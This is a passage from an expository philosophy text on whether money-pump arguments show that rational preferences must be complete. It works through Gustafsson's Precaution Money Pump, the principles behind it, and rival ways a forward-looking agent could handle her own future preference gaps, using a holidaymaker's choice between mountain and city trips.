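Gustafsson answers that Peterson's argument assumes the trader reasons myopically when she accepts B. If she were choosing only between A and B, with no later choice, she might well be free to choose either. In the pump, however, accepting B also lets her choose A− later, so she must decide between keeping A and taking a path on which she may end up with either B or A−. A principle about choosing between A and B doesn't settle that decision. Foresight therefore blocks Peterson's argument, but it remains open what a trader with foresight should do when she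 can't rule out that she will go on to choose A−.

Gustafsson makes the same objection to an argument from Rabinowicz, who used the two rankings described earlier. Each swap has one of the rankings in its favour, so a holidaymaker undecided between them can accept either offer without being irrational. Yet both rankings put A above A−, so Rabinowicz concludes that the holidaymaker's sequence of choices is irrational even though neither choice is. In the original example, she is myopic and considers each swap in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which she looks ahead and is confident that she will keep B, but is mistaken and still loses the 10 euros. Gustafsson rejects this version too, arguing that the irrationality of a whole sequence cannot lead her to avoid it unless something is wrong at some moment along the way.

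### Gaps or myopia

People without preference gaps can also miss a sure gain. Wentworth and Lorell note that it can be worth accepting a less preferred pizza to trade it later, for instance if many vegetarians are offering sausage in exchange for mushroom. Suppose John is choosing alone and has pepperoni. His preferences over the five toppings are complete, and he prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so if he trades myopically he will refuse mushroom and never get the sausage. The holidaymaker in the single-sweetening case likewise won't make an intermediate trade for the sake of a later one, so the case is poor evidence against her preference gap in particular.

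A myopic trader with complete and transitive preferences, however, cannot end up paying for what she already had in the single-souring pump. She only accepts things she finds at least as desirable as what she has, so by transitivity her final holding is at least as desirable to her as her first. The holidaymaker can, because gaps are not transitive. Gaps therefore create a danger for myopic traders that complete preferences do not, though only for those willing to trade across them.

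Such a loss doesn't show that the gap is irrational. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that if an agent does not know which trades are coming, or cannot reason backwards from them, this may be what causes its loss, rather than its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise treats the money-pump argument for completeness as depending on assumptions about how an agent may choose over a series of offers. The single-souring pump supports this, since the same preferences lead to a loss under one way of settling gaps but not under another.

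*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* goes further and argues that even a knowing loss need not count against the agent. In one of its cases, she first chooses A or B, and can then keep her choice or exchange it for a slightly worse version of the option she rejected. If she takes A and then switches to B−, she ends up with something worse than B, which she could have had. The paper still argues that she is no less rational than someone who stays with A, because each of her choices was between options that seemed incomparable, and options no longer available should not affect what she does now. This conclusion is hard to accept when the agent sees the whole decision tree and could easily have avoided the loss.

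A defender of completeness needs a money pump that works against a holidaymaker who foresees every offer and considers her own later choices. In the full argument, Gustafsson uses a longer series of offers to try to force such a person to pay.

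## The argument that exploitation makes completeness a requirement

A holidaymaker who looks ahead can avoid exploitation in the single-souring pump by refusing the second offer. Gustafsson therefore uses that pump only to argue for a rule of caution about future gaps, and then describes a longer series of offers in which anyone who follows the rule has to pay.

### Why the pump has to be forcing

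One problem with the single-souring pump is that the travel agent may only end up swapping one holiday for another. The argument's logic also raises problems. Gustafsson uses two principles to argue from exploitation to irrational preferences. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. More exactly, if an agent knows the whole decision problem, prefers X to X−, and would keep X by refusing every offer, then it is irrational for her to follow a plan that leaves her with X−.

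The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that the agent's preferences are also at fault. Under this principle, a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation.

This principle applies only if her preferences *force* the violation. In the single-souring pump she violates Unexploitability if she ends with A−, but her preferences equally allow her to stop at B. Gustafsson also grants that some further rule of choice might steer her away from the loss without conflicting with any of her preferences. For example, a habit of keeping what she has would prevent the loss. He therefore needs a pump in which her preferences leave her no way to avoid the loss.

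### From four premises to a rule of precaution

Suppose she makes both trades anyway and ends with A−. Which choice should she regret? When she took A−, she turned down B, which she doesn't prefer to A−. When she took B, she turned down A, which she does prefer to A−. So the mistake seems to lie in giving up A. Gustafsson turns this thought into an argument with four premises:

- *The Irrationality of Single Sourings.* An agent knows that she can either have X or move on to a choice between X− and Y, and she prefers X to X−. If she moves on and then takes X−, her sequence of choices is irrational.
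- *Rational Decomposition.* If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- *Future-Choice Independence.* Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. The same goes for her present beliefs and preferences.
- *Decision-Tree Separability.* What is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

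Under Future-Choice Independence, whether a choice is rational can still depend on what the agent predicts she will do later. Whether it is rational for a recovering gambler to enter a casino depends on what she can reasonably expect herself to do there, not on whether she actually places a bet. In 2016, Gustafsson held instead that giving up A is irrational if the agent later takes A−, but permissible if she later takes B. He now finds it implausible that a later choice could determine whether an earlier one was rational.

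From these premises he derives a rule called Minimal Unidimensional Precaution (Precaution). Suppose an agent who knows her whole decision problem can either take X or move on to a choice between X− and Y. If she prefers X to X− but does not prefer Y to X−, the rule requires her to take X. In the holidaymaker's case, X is A and Y is B, so she must keep A.

The derivation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose she gives up A without violating any requirement of rationality, so her beliefs and preferences are rational too. If she went on to take A−, whether or not she actually will, her beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same and, by Future-Choice Independence, still rational. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, her two choices together would be irrational, so by Rational Decomposition at least one of them would be irrational by itself. Taking A− would not be irrational,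 because by Separability its rationality depends only on how A− compares with B, and she prefers neither. So giving up A would be irrational. By Future-Choice Independence again, giving up A is irrational even if she goes on to take B, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof can assume that the agent's preferences are rational, because if they are not, the critic of incomplete preferences is already right that she is irrational.

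Precaution adds nothing for someone with complete and transitive preferences. If she does not prefer Y to X−, completeness implies that she finds X− at least as desirable as Y. Since she prefers X to X−, she also prefers X to Y by transitivity, and would take X without Precaution. Precaution makes a difference to the holidaymaker because she prefers neither A nor B to the other, and she still has a preferential gap between B and A−, even though A− leaves her 10 euros poorer.

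Gustafsson offers a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, though he considers the argument for it slightly less conclusive. Under this rule, she lists every result that each option could lead to if she made no irrational choice afterwards. Moving on is irrational if it could lead to something worse than a possible result of staying put, while staying put could not lead to anything worse than a possible result of moving on. In the single-souring pump, giving up A could lead to A−, which is worse than A, or to B, which is not better. She keeps A under either rule, so the single-souring pump fails.

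### Losses on both sides

Precaution doesn't help the holidaymaker avoid the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond. She has A, and the travel agent offers her B. If she accepts, he offers her A− for B, as before. If she refuses, he offers her B− for A. Accepting B could therefore leave her with A− when she could have had A, and refusing it could leave her with B− when she could have had B. Precaution doesn't apply to her first choice, because neither option settles what she gets. Precautionary backward induction gives her no guidance either, since each option could lead to something worse than the other might give her.

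She cannot avoid the danger, but the scheme is a poor one for the travel agent. Suppose she flips a fair coin at every gap, so that she ends with A, A−, B or B− a quarter of the time each. He collects 10 euros in half the rounds, but he gives up the city week (B) in half the rounds. If B is worth d euros more to him than A, his average profit is (10 − d)/2 euros a round. He makes money only if d is less than 10, the same condition as for the single-souring pump.

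The holidaymaker is also not clearly worse off. She prefers her original booking, A, to only one of the four possible results, A−. If she ends with B−, she has paid 10 euros more than she needed to for that city, but she doesn't prefer A to B−.

One might think it irrational for her to end with B− when she could have had B, whether or not anyone profits. Gustafsson admits, about a similar pump for cyclic preferences, that money pumps would be much easier to construct if this were so. It would also make this pump more powerful. The proof of Precaution would extend to both of her opening moves, since each could end in a soured version of something she could have had. Either opening move would then be irrational, and it would follow directly from Preferential Invulnerability that her preferential gap is irrational.

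Gustafsson rejects this shortcut because it would count everyone as irrational. Suppose the travel agent offers her 10 euros, then another 10, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she never stops, she has to return all of it and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. So even someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom must end up with less than she could have had, though she can avoid paying by stopping. Gustafsson concludes that paying an exploiter for what one could have kept proves irrationality, but passing up a sure gain does not.

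This is in slight tension with the Irrationality of Single Sourings. That premise implies that it is irrational for her to take A− after giving up a chance of A, even when walking away would not have left her with A. In such a case no exploiter has taken anything from her, and the only complaint is that she could have done better. The endless series doesn't refute the premise, since the premise covers just two choices. But a critic may wonder why doing worse than one could have is irrational in a tree with two choice nodes and excusable in Hammond's tree, which has three.

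### Four offers and a payment

Gustafsson needs a series of offers in which the holidaymaker pays for her original booking and no rational choice would have let her avoid paying. He finds one by using Precaution against her. Let A−− be the mountain week with 20 euros less. The holidaymaker's gap between the mountains and the city is wide enough that these small sums don't close it, so she has a gap between A−− and B, and between A and B−. She starts with A and knows that the travel agent will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

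| Node | What the travel agent offers | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the mountains for a fee of 10 euros | A− | She goes to node 2 |
| 2 | Keep the mountains for a fee of 20 euros | A−− | She goes to node 3 |
| 3 | Swap the mountains for the city | B | She goes to node 4 |
| 4 | Swap the mountains for the city and pay 10 euros | B− | A |

This is the Precaution Money Pump. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

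At node 4 she has a gap between A and B−. Neither choice would be irrational, so she can't rule out either.

At node 3 she can take B, or refuse it and then choose between B− and A. She prefers B to B− and does not prefer A to B−, so Precaution applies, with B as the sure thing, and she must take B.

At node 2, she can pay 20 euros and end up with A−−, or refuse and get B. She has a preferential gap between these options, so she might choose either.

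At node 1 she can pay 10 euros and end up with A−, or refuse and effectively face a choice between A−− and B. She prefers A− to A−− and does not prefer B to A−−. Precaution applies again, so she must take A−.

So she pays 10 euros for a holiday that she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. Because Precaution requires her to accept the opening offer and Unexploitability forbids it, she violates a requirement of rationality whatever she does. By Preferential Invulnerability, her preferences are therefore at fault.

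The later offers affect her choices even though she never accepts them. The offer of B− at node 4 makes it unsafe to refuse B at node 3, which puts A out of reach. The fee of 20 euros at node 2 then makes the fee of 10 euros at node 1 look like the safe option.

If she were indifferent between A and B, she would not be exploited. She would prefer A to B− and keep it at node 4, so she could refuse B at node 3 without risk. At node 2 she would refuse to pay 20 euros for something no better than what she could get for free, and at node 1 she would refuse to pay 10. A strict preference for either holiday would also protect her.

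Gustafsson strengthens the argument where backward induction is open to attack. To decide at node 1, the holidaymaker predicts what she would do at nodes 3 and 4. But this reasoning implies that she could reach node 4 only by choosing irrationally, and it is not obvious why someone who has just chosen irrationally should trust herself to be rational from then on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, dealt with this worry for cyclic preferences by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice.

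The same assumption is enough here, though it takes three steps:

1. Suppose she could reach all four nodes without an irrational choice. Then she can trust herself at each of them, and Precaution forbids her to refuse B at node 3. But she can get to node 4 only by refusing B, so the supposition is false.
2. Suppose she could reach nodes 2 and 3 in this way, but not node 4. Then refusing B is irrational and she would take it. At node 2 she might do either thing, so Precaution forbids her to refuse at node 1. But then she cannot reach node 2 without an irrational choice, and this supposition is false too.
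3. Suppose she could reach node 2, but not node 3. Then refusing at node 2 is irrational, and she would pay the 20 euros. At node 1 she would be choosing between paying 10 euros and paying 20, and she prefers to pay 10. Once again refusing at node 1 is irrational.

So she cannot even reach node 2 without an irrational choice, and she must pay at node 1. The last step doesn't use Precaution, since by then she is only choosing between a small fee and a larger one.

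The loss can be made large if her preferential gaps persist despite small differences in money. Gustafsson can then add more rounds, each with slightly different payments, before these four offers, until her first choice is between paying a large sum at once and facing the whole series.

### What the argument assumes

Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions that may be false, so their conclusions are not theorems. Gustafsson explicitly lists the ten assumptions his argument uses.

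| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Every gap survives some small loss to at least one of the two options |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | A gap that survives a small loss to one option also survives some loss to the other |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts her later choices and acts on the predictions, at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice |
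| Decision-Tree Separability | Only what she can still reach bears on what is rational now |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Passing up X and then taking X− is an irrational sequence |
| Rational Decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, if beliefs and preferences are in order |
| Future-Choice Independence | Later choices do not settle whether an earlier one was rational |
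| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that force irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all |
| Possibility of the tree | Someone could really face the four offers |

Weak Insensitivity to Souring is his stipulation about what to count as a gap. The Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence are used only to support Precaution, so someone who already accepts Precaution can do without them.

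Several of the other premises, such as Separability and Unexploitability, also support his argument against cyclic preferences. Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity applies only to preferential gaps. Preferential Invulnerability and the assumption that the decision tree is possible apply more widely, but they raise particular difficulties in the argument about gaps.

### Must a gap tolerate small losses on both sides?

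The pump works only if the holidaymaker's gap survives a loss to each holiday. The gap between A−− and B leaves her free to choose either option at node 2, and the gap between B− and A does the same at node 4. But the stipulation guarantees only that her gap survives a loss to one of the two holidays. If it survived a loss of 10 or 20 euros on the mountain holiday, but a loss of even one cent on the city holiday made her prefer the mountains, she would keep A at node 4. Precaution would then not apply at node 3, and the pump would fail.

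Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity excludes such lopsided gaps. Gustafsson reasons that a gap involves some perplexity about how two options compare, and if that perplexity persists when one option is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the other is. This is more an appeal to intuition than an argument, but representing the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions supports it. If she has a gap between A and B, at least one function ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, each by some margin. A loss smaller than those margins changes neither ranking, whichever holiday it is taken from. So the gap is symmetrical, provided that money comes in small enough amounts.

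There can be an exception because money does not come in arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose one function gives A 100 and B 60, while another gives A 60 and B 60.5, and the smallest coin is worth 1 on both. Taking a coin from A lowers its values to 99 and 59, which are still above B on the first function and below B on the second, so the gap remains. Taking a coin from B lowers its values to 59 and 59.5, which are below A on both functions, so the gap closes.

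For cases like this, Gustafsson suggests replacing a certain loss with a chance of a loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing the coin lowers B's averages only to 59.9 and 60.4, and the gap remains. The exploiter then gets the coin only some of the time, but he still risks nothing.

Some options may have no soured version. A person might be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it is hard to see what a slightly worse way of never existing would be. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the theory to options that could result from a decision the agent might face.

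If Symmetry failed, the argument would not cover a few lopsided gaps, so it would not show that completeness is strictly required. But the gaps that philosophers usually defend are not lopsided. If 500 euros more for the lawyer doesn't settle the choice between law and the clarinet, nobody expects 500 euros less for the clarinettist to settle it. If the rest of the argument works, those gaps are irrational whether or not Symmetry holds in general.

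### No rational luck

Preferential Invulnerability rests on the idea that there is no rational luck. On this view, if a preference would force the holidaymaker to be irrational when dealing with a particular travel agent, then it is irrational even if she never meets that agent.

Gustafsson claims only that incomplete preferences can put an agent in a situation where she has no rational option. Showing that such preferences usually benefit people therefore would not refute the claim. If an eccentric paid her a million euros a year to keep her preferences incomplete, they would be very useful to her, but they could still put her in that situation.

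A critic can resist the argument by accepting that luck matters. On this view, a perfectly reasonable person could, through no fault of her own, end up in a situation where every option breaks some rule. Gustafsson compares his idea to the debate about moral luck, but the comparison doesn't settle the question because philosophers disagree about whether luck can make a person morally worse.

A defender of gaps doesn't have to go that far. Which preferences Preferential Invulnerability rules out depends on what rationality requires. If it required never passing up a sure gain, the endless series of 10-euro offers would force everyone to violate that requirement, and by Preferential Invulnerability everyone's preferences would be irrational. Gustafsson responds by denying that this is a requirement. In the same way, the defender can agree that no rational preference forces anyone into irrationality,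 note that someone with a gap cannot satisfy both Precaution and Unexploitability in the four-offer tree, and conclude that Precaution is not a requirement.

This reply is fair, but Gustafsson argues for Precaution from four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

### Could anyone face these offers?

Preferential Invulnerability covers only possible situations, so the argument works only if the four-offer tree is possible. The tree is obviously possible for two package holidays and harder to imagine for careers, but a law firm and an orchestra could draw up contracts that make the four offers.

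The difficulty is with preferences between things no one could ever choose between. Gustafsson discusses John Broome's example of cyclic preferences. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are his two options, because staying at home would then be cowardly, which it isn't when the alternative is Rome. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. That preference completes a cycle, but he can never act on it, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative.

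Gustafsson solves this by restricting how finely one may distinguish outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them. The man may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. He could in principle choose staying at home without being a coward over mountaineering, so the money pump can still be used against him. Gustafsson handles unchoosable options in the same way when he argues for completeness.

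It is less clear that this works for every gap. Suppose the holidaymaker values the city week partly because it comes as a surprise. It seems perfectly rational to care about surprises, but in the pump she knows every offer in advance, so nobody can offer her a surprise holiday at node 3. Someone could raise the same objection about other goods whose value depends on how one gets them. These exceptions don't protect gaps between ordinary holidays or careers from the argument, but completeness covers every pair of options, and for some pairs the decision tree the argument needs may not exist.

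Gustafsson also stipulates that all plans are available at each node of these trees, meaning that the agent could follow them intentionally. So the holidaymaker could have kept A by planning to refuse every offer and carrying out the plan. But this stipulation also invites the most natural objection to the argument.

### The harmless choice at the end

She can refuse all four offers and keep A at node 4, or refuse the two fees and take B at node 3. Neither plan costs her anything, and she doesn't prefer any other available result to either of these. Precaution forbids both plans on the ground that she might choose badly along the way, even though the choices are hers. Precautions usually guard against things outside a person's control, or against weaknesses she knows she has, as with the gambler at the casino.

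The objection is stronger here than it would be for someone with cyclic preferences. Critics say the cyclic agent cannot secure A at the start because she cannot make her later self choose it. Gustafsson answers that her preferences are the cause, since in the Upfront Money Pump she would give up A at the last node because she strictly prefers C. The holidaymaker has no such preference at node 4. Her gap leaves her free to keep A, and puts A out of reach only in combination with Precaution.

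Her case looks even stronger if she knows how she deals with gaps in her preferences. Suppose she always keeps her present booking unless she strictly prefers what is on offer, and is certain she will continue to. Then she is certain that she would refuse B− at node 4, so she sees no risk in refusing B at node 3 and seems to need no precautions.

Gustafsson replies that the derivation of Precaution does not assume anything about the agent's beliefs. Its four premises should be at least as plausible when she is certain of her later choice as when she is in doubt, and if they are true, Precaution applies in both cases. He suspects that the objection seems appealing because of a different idea, that someone who is certain she will follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. If that were so, choosing B− at node 4 would be irrational and the argument would fail. But Separability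 rules this out, because a rule she expected to follow is not among the things she can still reach. Gustafsson argues separately against one version of the idea, which he calls the Conservative Approach and which requires her to stick to an adopted plan unless she prefers to depart from it.

The reply is logically correct, but it can also count against the premises. If four premises imply that a person must pay 10 euros to protect herself from a choice she is certain not to make, it is reasonable to treat that as evidence that one of them is false.

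Doubt about her later choice doesn't help Precaution much either. Suppose she treats that choice as a lottery and ranks lotteries by their average utility on each of her two functions. As before, one function gives the mountains 100 and the city 60, the other gives the mountains 60 and the city 100, and 10 euros are worth 1 on both. If she refuses B at node 3 and has a probability p of choosing B− at node 4, her averages are 100 − 41p and 60 + 39p. Taking B gives her 60 and 100. She prefers B only if 100 − 41p is no higher than 60, so p must be at least 40/41, or about 98 per cent. If a fair coin would settle her choice at node 4, she has a gap at node 3 and may refuse B. Similarly, at node 1 she prefers paying 10 euros only if she is at least 98 per cent sure that she would otherwise pay 20.

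The thought that she has something to lose and nothing to gain is therefore misleading. It would be right if she were indifferent between A and B, because then any chance of B− would make her prefer B. But a gap that persists despite a certain loss of 10 euros also persists despite a small chance of that loss. Gustafsson can answer that Precaution is not a rule about averages, and that her preferences give her no basis for assigning a probability to her choice between options she cannot rank. In that case, the rule's only support is its four premises.

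The premises are hardest to defend if the holidaymaker is certain that she would keep A at node 4, refuses B for that reason, and then takes B− after all. She has lost 10 euros on the city week, and it is hard to say where she went wrong. Refusing B was sensible given what she expected, and at node 4 she had no preference for A. Gustafsson's principles imply that refusing B was irrational all along. Rabinowicz, who suggested a case of this kind, would say that the sequence was irrational although neither choice was, which means giving up Rational Decomposition. On Gustafsson's 2016 view, refusing B was irrational only because of what followed, which contradicts Future-Choice Independence. Someone who thinks that her tie-breaking rule still bound her at node 4 has to reject Separability, and someone who thinks her choices were not irrational even taken together has to reject the Irrationality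 of Single Sourings.

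## How an agent that looks ahead handles its own future gaps

Before the holidaymaker gives up A in the single-souring pump, she needs to know whether she would go on to take B or A−, but her preferences do not determine which. Gustafsson argues that she must guard against both choices, and his four-offer pump works only if she does. But she could also form an expectation about what she will do, and different ways of forming it lead to different results in the same decision trees.

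### Why backward induction stalls at a gap

Backward induction replaces each later choice with its predicted result. If the holidaymaker strictly preferred A− to B, she could treat the second node as A− and compare it with A. But she has a gap between A− and B, so neither choice would be irrational. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not know which of the two she will choose.

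Agents with complete preferences face similar uncertainty when two options tie, but for them it is harmless. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains why backward induction works for someone who maximises expected utility. A plan's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its branches, so the best plan consists of the best continuation at every node. Tied continuations have the same expected utility, so it does not matter which one the agent expects to choose. If the holidaymaker had transitive preferences and were indifferent between A− and B, both would be worse than A, and she would keep A without having to predict which of the two she would otherwise choose.

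At a gap, no single number can stand in for the node. Suppose two utility scales together represent her preferences:

| | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Scale 2 | 5 | 4 | 12 |

At the second node, A− is much better than B on the first scale and much worse on the second. So she can't evaluate giving up A until she has some view about what she will choose later.

### Two degrees of caution

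An agent who uses precautionary backward induction considers every choice she might later make without being irrational, so she doesn't need to predict which one she will make. This method requires her to keep A.

When Gustafsson argues for transitivity, he uses a milder rule, which he calls dominance backward induction. It also forbids an option if one of its possible outcomes is worse than one of the alternative's, but only if every possible outcome of the alternative is *at least as desirable* as every possible outcome of the option. This rule does not forbid the holidaymaker from giving up A, because A is not at least as desirable to her as B.

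The two rules are equivalent for someone with complete preferences, because if B is not better than A, then A is at least as desirable as B. They differ only when the agent has gaps in her preferences, so the ordinary idea that nobody should risk a loss with nothing to gain is no reason to prefer either rule. Under the milder rule, she could give up A and then take A− without choosing irrationally at either node. Gustafsson's premises exclude that, so he needs the stronger rule here.

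### A probability for each choice

The agent could treat her later choice as a matter of chance instead of guarding against every possibility. Rabinowicz (1995) describes this approach for ties in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article on sequential choice. The agent assumes she is equally likely to make any of the equally good moves at a later node and reasons backwards from there.

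Suppose the holidaymaker likewise expects a fair coin to decide between A− and B at her gap. On the first scale, going on is worth (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and keeping A is worth 10. On the second, going on is worth (4 + 12)/2 = 8 and keeping A is worth 5. Each option is better on one scale, so she also has a gap between keeping A and going on, and she may go on. If she does, she ends up with A− half the time.

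As in the four-offer pump, this result would change only if the bad choice were highly probable. If she expects to take A− with probability p, going on is worth 9p on the first scale and 12 − 8p on the second, so she must keep A only if p is at least 87.5 per cent. If the fee were one euro instead of ten, the threshold would be almost 99 per cent. The precaution rule applies in the same way to losses of any size, but a smaller loss gives her less reason to be careful.

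Having no basis for any particular probability does not automatically return her to the stronger caution. Suppose she considers every value of p from 0 to 1 and requires herself to keep A only if keeping it is better at every value. She could still go on, because she has a gap for any p below 7/8.

This method mistakenly treats the holidaymaker's own choice as a chance event, like a coin toss, when she can decide to take B. If she goes on because the lottery is acceptable and then takes A−, it is a weak defence that she had given herself only an even chance of taking it.

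### A tie-breaking rule that she knows

An agent who knows how she settles gaps in her preferences can predict what she will choose. When her preferences leave the matter open, she may always choose the city, always choose the mountains, always keep what she has, or always take what is offered. None of these rules requires her to choose something she likes less than an available alternative.

In the single-souring tree, an agent who looks ahead avoids ending with A− under all four rules. If she favours the city, she expects to end with B and can safely go on. If her rule is to keep what she holds, she keeps A at the first node, though she would also end with B if she went on. Under the other two rules, she would take A− at the second node. She foresees this and prefers A to A−, so she keeps A.

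Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, in discussing cyclic preferences, gives a general reason why an agent who looks ahead can avoid a money pump. If she can end the offers by refusing, and correctly expects trading to lead to a definite result that she likes less than what she already has, she will not trade. This reasoning doesn't assume complete preferences, so it also applies to an agent with gaps.

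Gustafsson considers another way to reach a definite prediction, called forward induction, in which the agent assumes that her past choices were rational. Once she has given up A, she would reason that this was rational only if she now takes B, so she would take B. Gustafsson rejects the method because A is no longer available at the second node. He compares letting the lost option influence her to worrying about a sunk cost, and asks why it should matter to her now whether her earlier choice was rational.

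### Splitting the tree

The splitting procedure, which Rabinowicz describes in the Swedish article, also uses definite predictions but needs no general rule for settling gaps. The article draws on his longer paper, *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). When several moves at a later node are equally good, the agent makes one copy of the decision problem for each of them. In each copy, she assumes she would make that move and solves the rest of the tree by backward induction. She then compares the solutions and adopts the best plan. The economist Geir Asheim (1997) used a similar method to refine backward induction in games.

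Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the procedure from ties to gaps. The single-souring tree has two copies:

- If she would take A− at the second node, the first choice is between A and A−, so she keeps A.
- If she would take B at the second node, the first choice is between A and B, so either is acceptable.

The solutions are A and B. She has a gap between them, so she may either keep A or go on with the plan to take B. No copy has A− as its solution.

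Splitting thus permits everything she could reasonably want from this tree and excludes only the loss. Caution excludes the loss too, but it also excludes B, which she could have chosen if the travel agent had offered her all three holidays at once.

The procedure depends on the substantial assumption, which Rabinowicz states openly, that an agent will keep following a plan unless she has a positive reason to depart from it. If she plans to take B, she has no such reason at the second node, because she doesn't prefer A− to B. But she has no positive reason to stick to B either. For anyone who thinks she might therefore take A−, and so rejects the prediction that she will take B, Rabinowicz suggests assigning equal probabilities to the two choices instead.

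Even with the assumption, splitting does not always prevent a loss. Petersen proves that splitting can fail when an agent combines it with a choice rule called strong maximality, and proposes a different rule to fix the problem.

### The four-offer pump without precaution

Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump offers the holidaymaker A− at node 1, A−− at node 2, B at node 3, and B− at node 4. She keeps A if she refuses all four. If each 10 euros is worth one point on both scales, A−− scores 8 and 3, and B− scores −1 and 11, so the gaps between A−− and B and between A and B− remain.

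Suppose first that she expects to flip a fair coin at every gap. Node 4 is worth 4.5 on the first scale and 8 on the second. At node 3 she compares this with B, which scores 0 and 12, and has another gap. She therefore values node 3 at 2.25 and 10 and, continuing backwards, node 2 at 5.125 and 6.5. At node 1 she compares node 2 with A−, which scores 9 and 4. She has a gap there too, so nothing requires her to pay.

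She may still pay. If she also flips a coin at node 1, she ends up with A− half the time and A−− a quarter of the time, so three times out of four she pays for the holiday she could have kept for free. Her average payment, including the fee for B−, is about 10.63 euros, slightly more than the 10 euros that caution would have cost her. A person who actually settles gaps by flipping coins therefore has little reason to think her way of choosing is better than the cautious agent's.

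Next, suppose that she always keeps what she has at a gap, and knows that she does. She would keep A at node 4, and therefore also at node 3. At nodes 1 and 2 she would be paying for something she is going to keep anyway, so she refuses. She ends with A and pays nothing. If she instead favoured the city at every gap, she would end with B, also without paying.

The result is very different if she habitually takes whatever is on offer. She would take B− at node 4, so at node 3 she takes B, which she prefers. At node 2 she has a gap between A−− and B, so she would take A−−. At node 1 she therefore chooses between paying 10 euros and paying 20, and pays 10. Her foresight is perfect, but she can't end the offers by refusing. Rabinowicz's pump against cyclic preferences relies on the same weakness. In that pump, the exploiter makes three offers in all, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it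 the next time instead of stopping.

The splitting procedure divides the four-offer tree into five copies, because only some predictions create a further gap at an earlier node. In the copy where the agent would keep A at node 4 and refuse B at node 3, the solution is A. In two others, she would take B at node 3 and A−− at node 2, and the solution is A−. In the remaining two, she would take B at node 3 and refuse A−− at node 2, so she has a gap between A− and B at node 1. The solutions across all five copies are A, A− and B. Since she prefers A to A−, she drops A− and chooses a plan that leads to A or B.

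| How she handles later gaps | Single-souring pump | Four-offer pump | Sure loss in the four-offer pump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Keeps A | Pays for A− | Yes |
| Milder caution | A, B or A− | Any of the five results | No, but she may lose |
| A fair coin | A− half the time if she goes on | Any of the five results | No, but she may lose |
| Keeps what she has | Keeps A | Keeps A | No |
| Takes what is on offer | Keeps A | Pays for A− | Yes |
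| Splitting | A or B | A or B | No |

Her preferences are the same in every row, and another habit would avoid the loss in the fifth. That loss is therefore a good reason for her to change her habit but a weak reason to close her gaps. The pump forces every forward-looking agent with these preferences to pay only if rationality requires the stronger form of caution. Gustafsson thinks it does, and his derivation does not depend on which method of prediction she uses. So anyone who doubts one of his four premises has little reason to worry about the pump itself.

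Sometimes an agent does have a good reason to pay for protection against her own later choices. Rabinowicz describes someone who prefers a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If an event with an 11 per cent probability occurs, she can choose between a certain million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million. At the start, she prefers to plan on the gamble, since that gives her a 10 per cent chance of 5 million overall. But once the event has occurred, she prefers the certain million. Foreseeing this, she pays a small fee at the start to remove the choice and keep only the gamble.

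She could have had the same gamble without the fee only by later choosing against her preference, so she can argue that the free plan was not feasible for her. The holidaymaker who pays at node 1 can't argue this, because refusing every offer would never require her to choose something she likes less than what she could get by accepting. Whether refusing every offer is feasible for her depends entirely on how she expects to settle her gaps.

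### Hammond's argument from consistency

Peter Hammond, who devised the dual-souring pump, has an argument for completeness that needs no exploiter. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) places two requirements on behaviour in decision trees. Consequentialism requires that what an agent may end up with depend only on which consequences are available, not on the shape of the tree. Consistency in subtrees requires that her permissible choices at a later node be the same as if the tree had started there. Hammond argues that behaviour that meets both requirements in every tree must follow a preference ordering, and that preferences over lotteries must also satisfy independence. Independence implies that replacing one possible prize with a better one always makes a lottery better.

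The single-souring tree shows how the two requirements together conflict with a gap. If the holidaymaker chooses once among A, A− and B, maximality permits A and B but not A−. Consequentialism requires the two-stage tree to permit the same results, so she may go on and take B. But if the tree had started at the second node, she would have been permitted to take either A− or B. Consistency in subtrees therefore permits her to take A− after going on, so the two-stage tree permits a result that consequentialism excludes.

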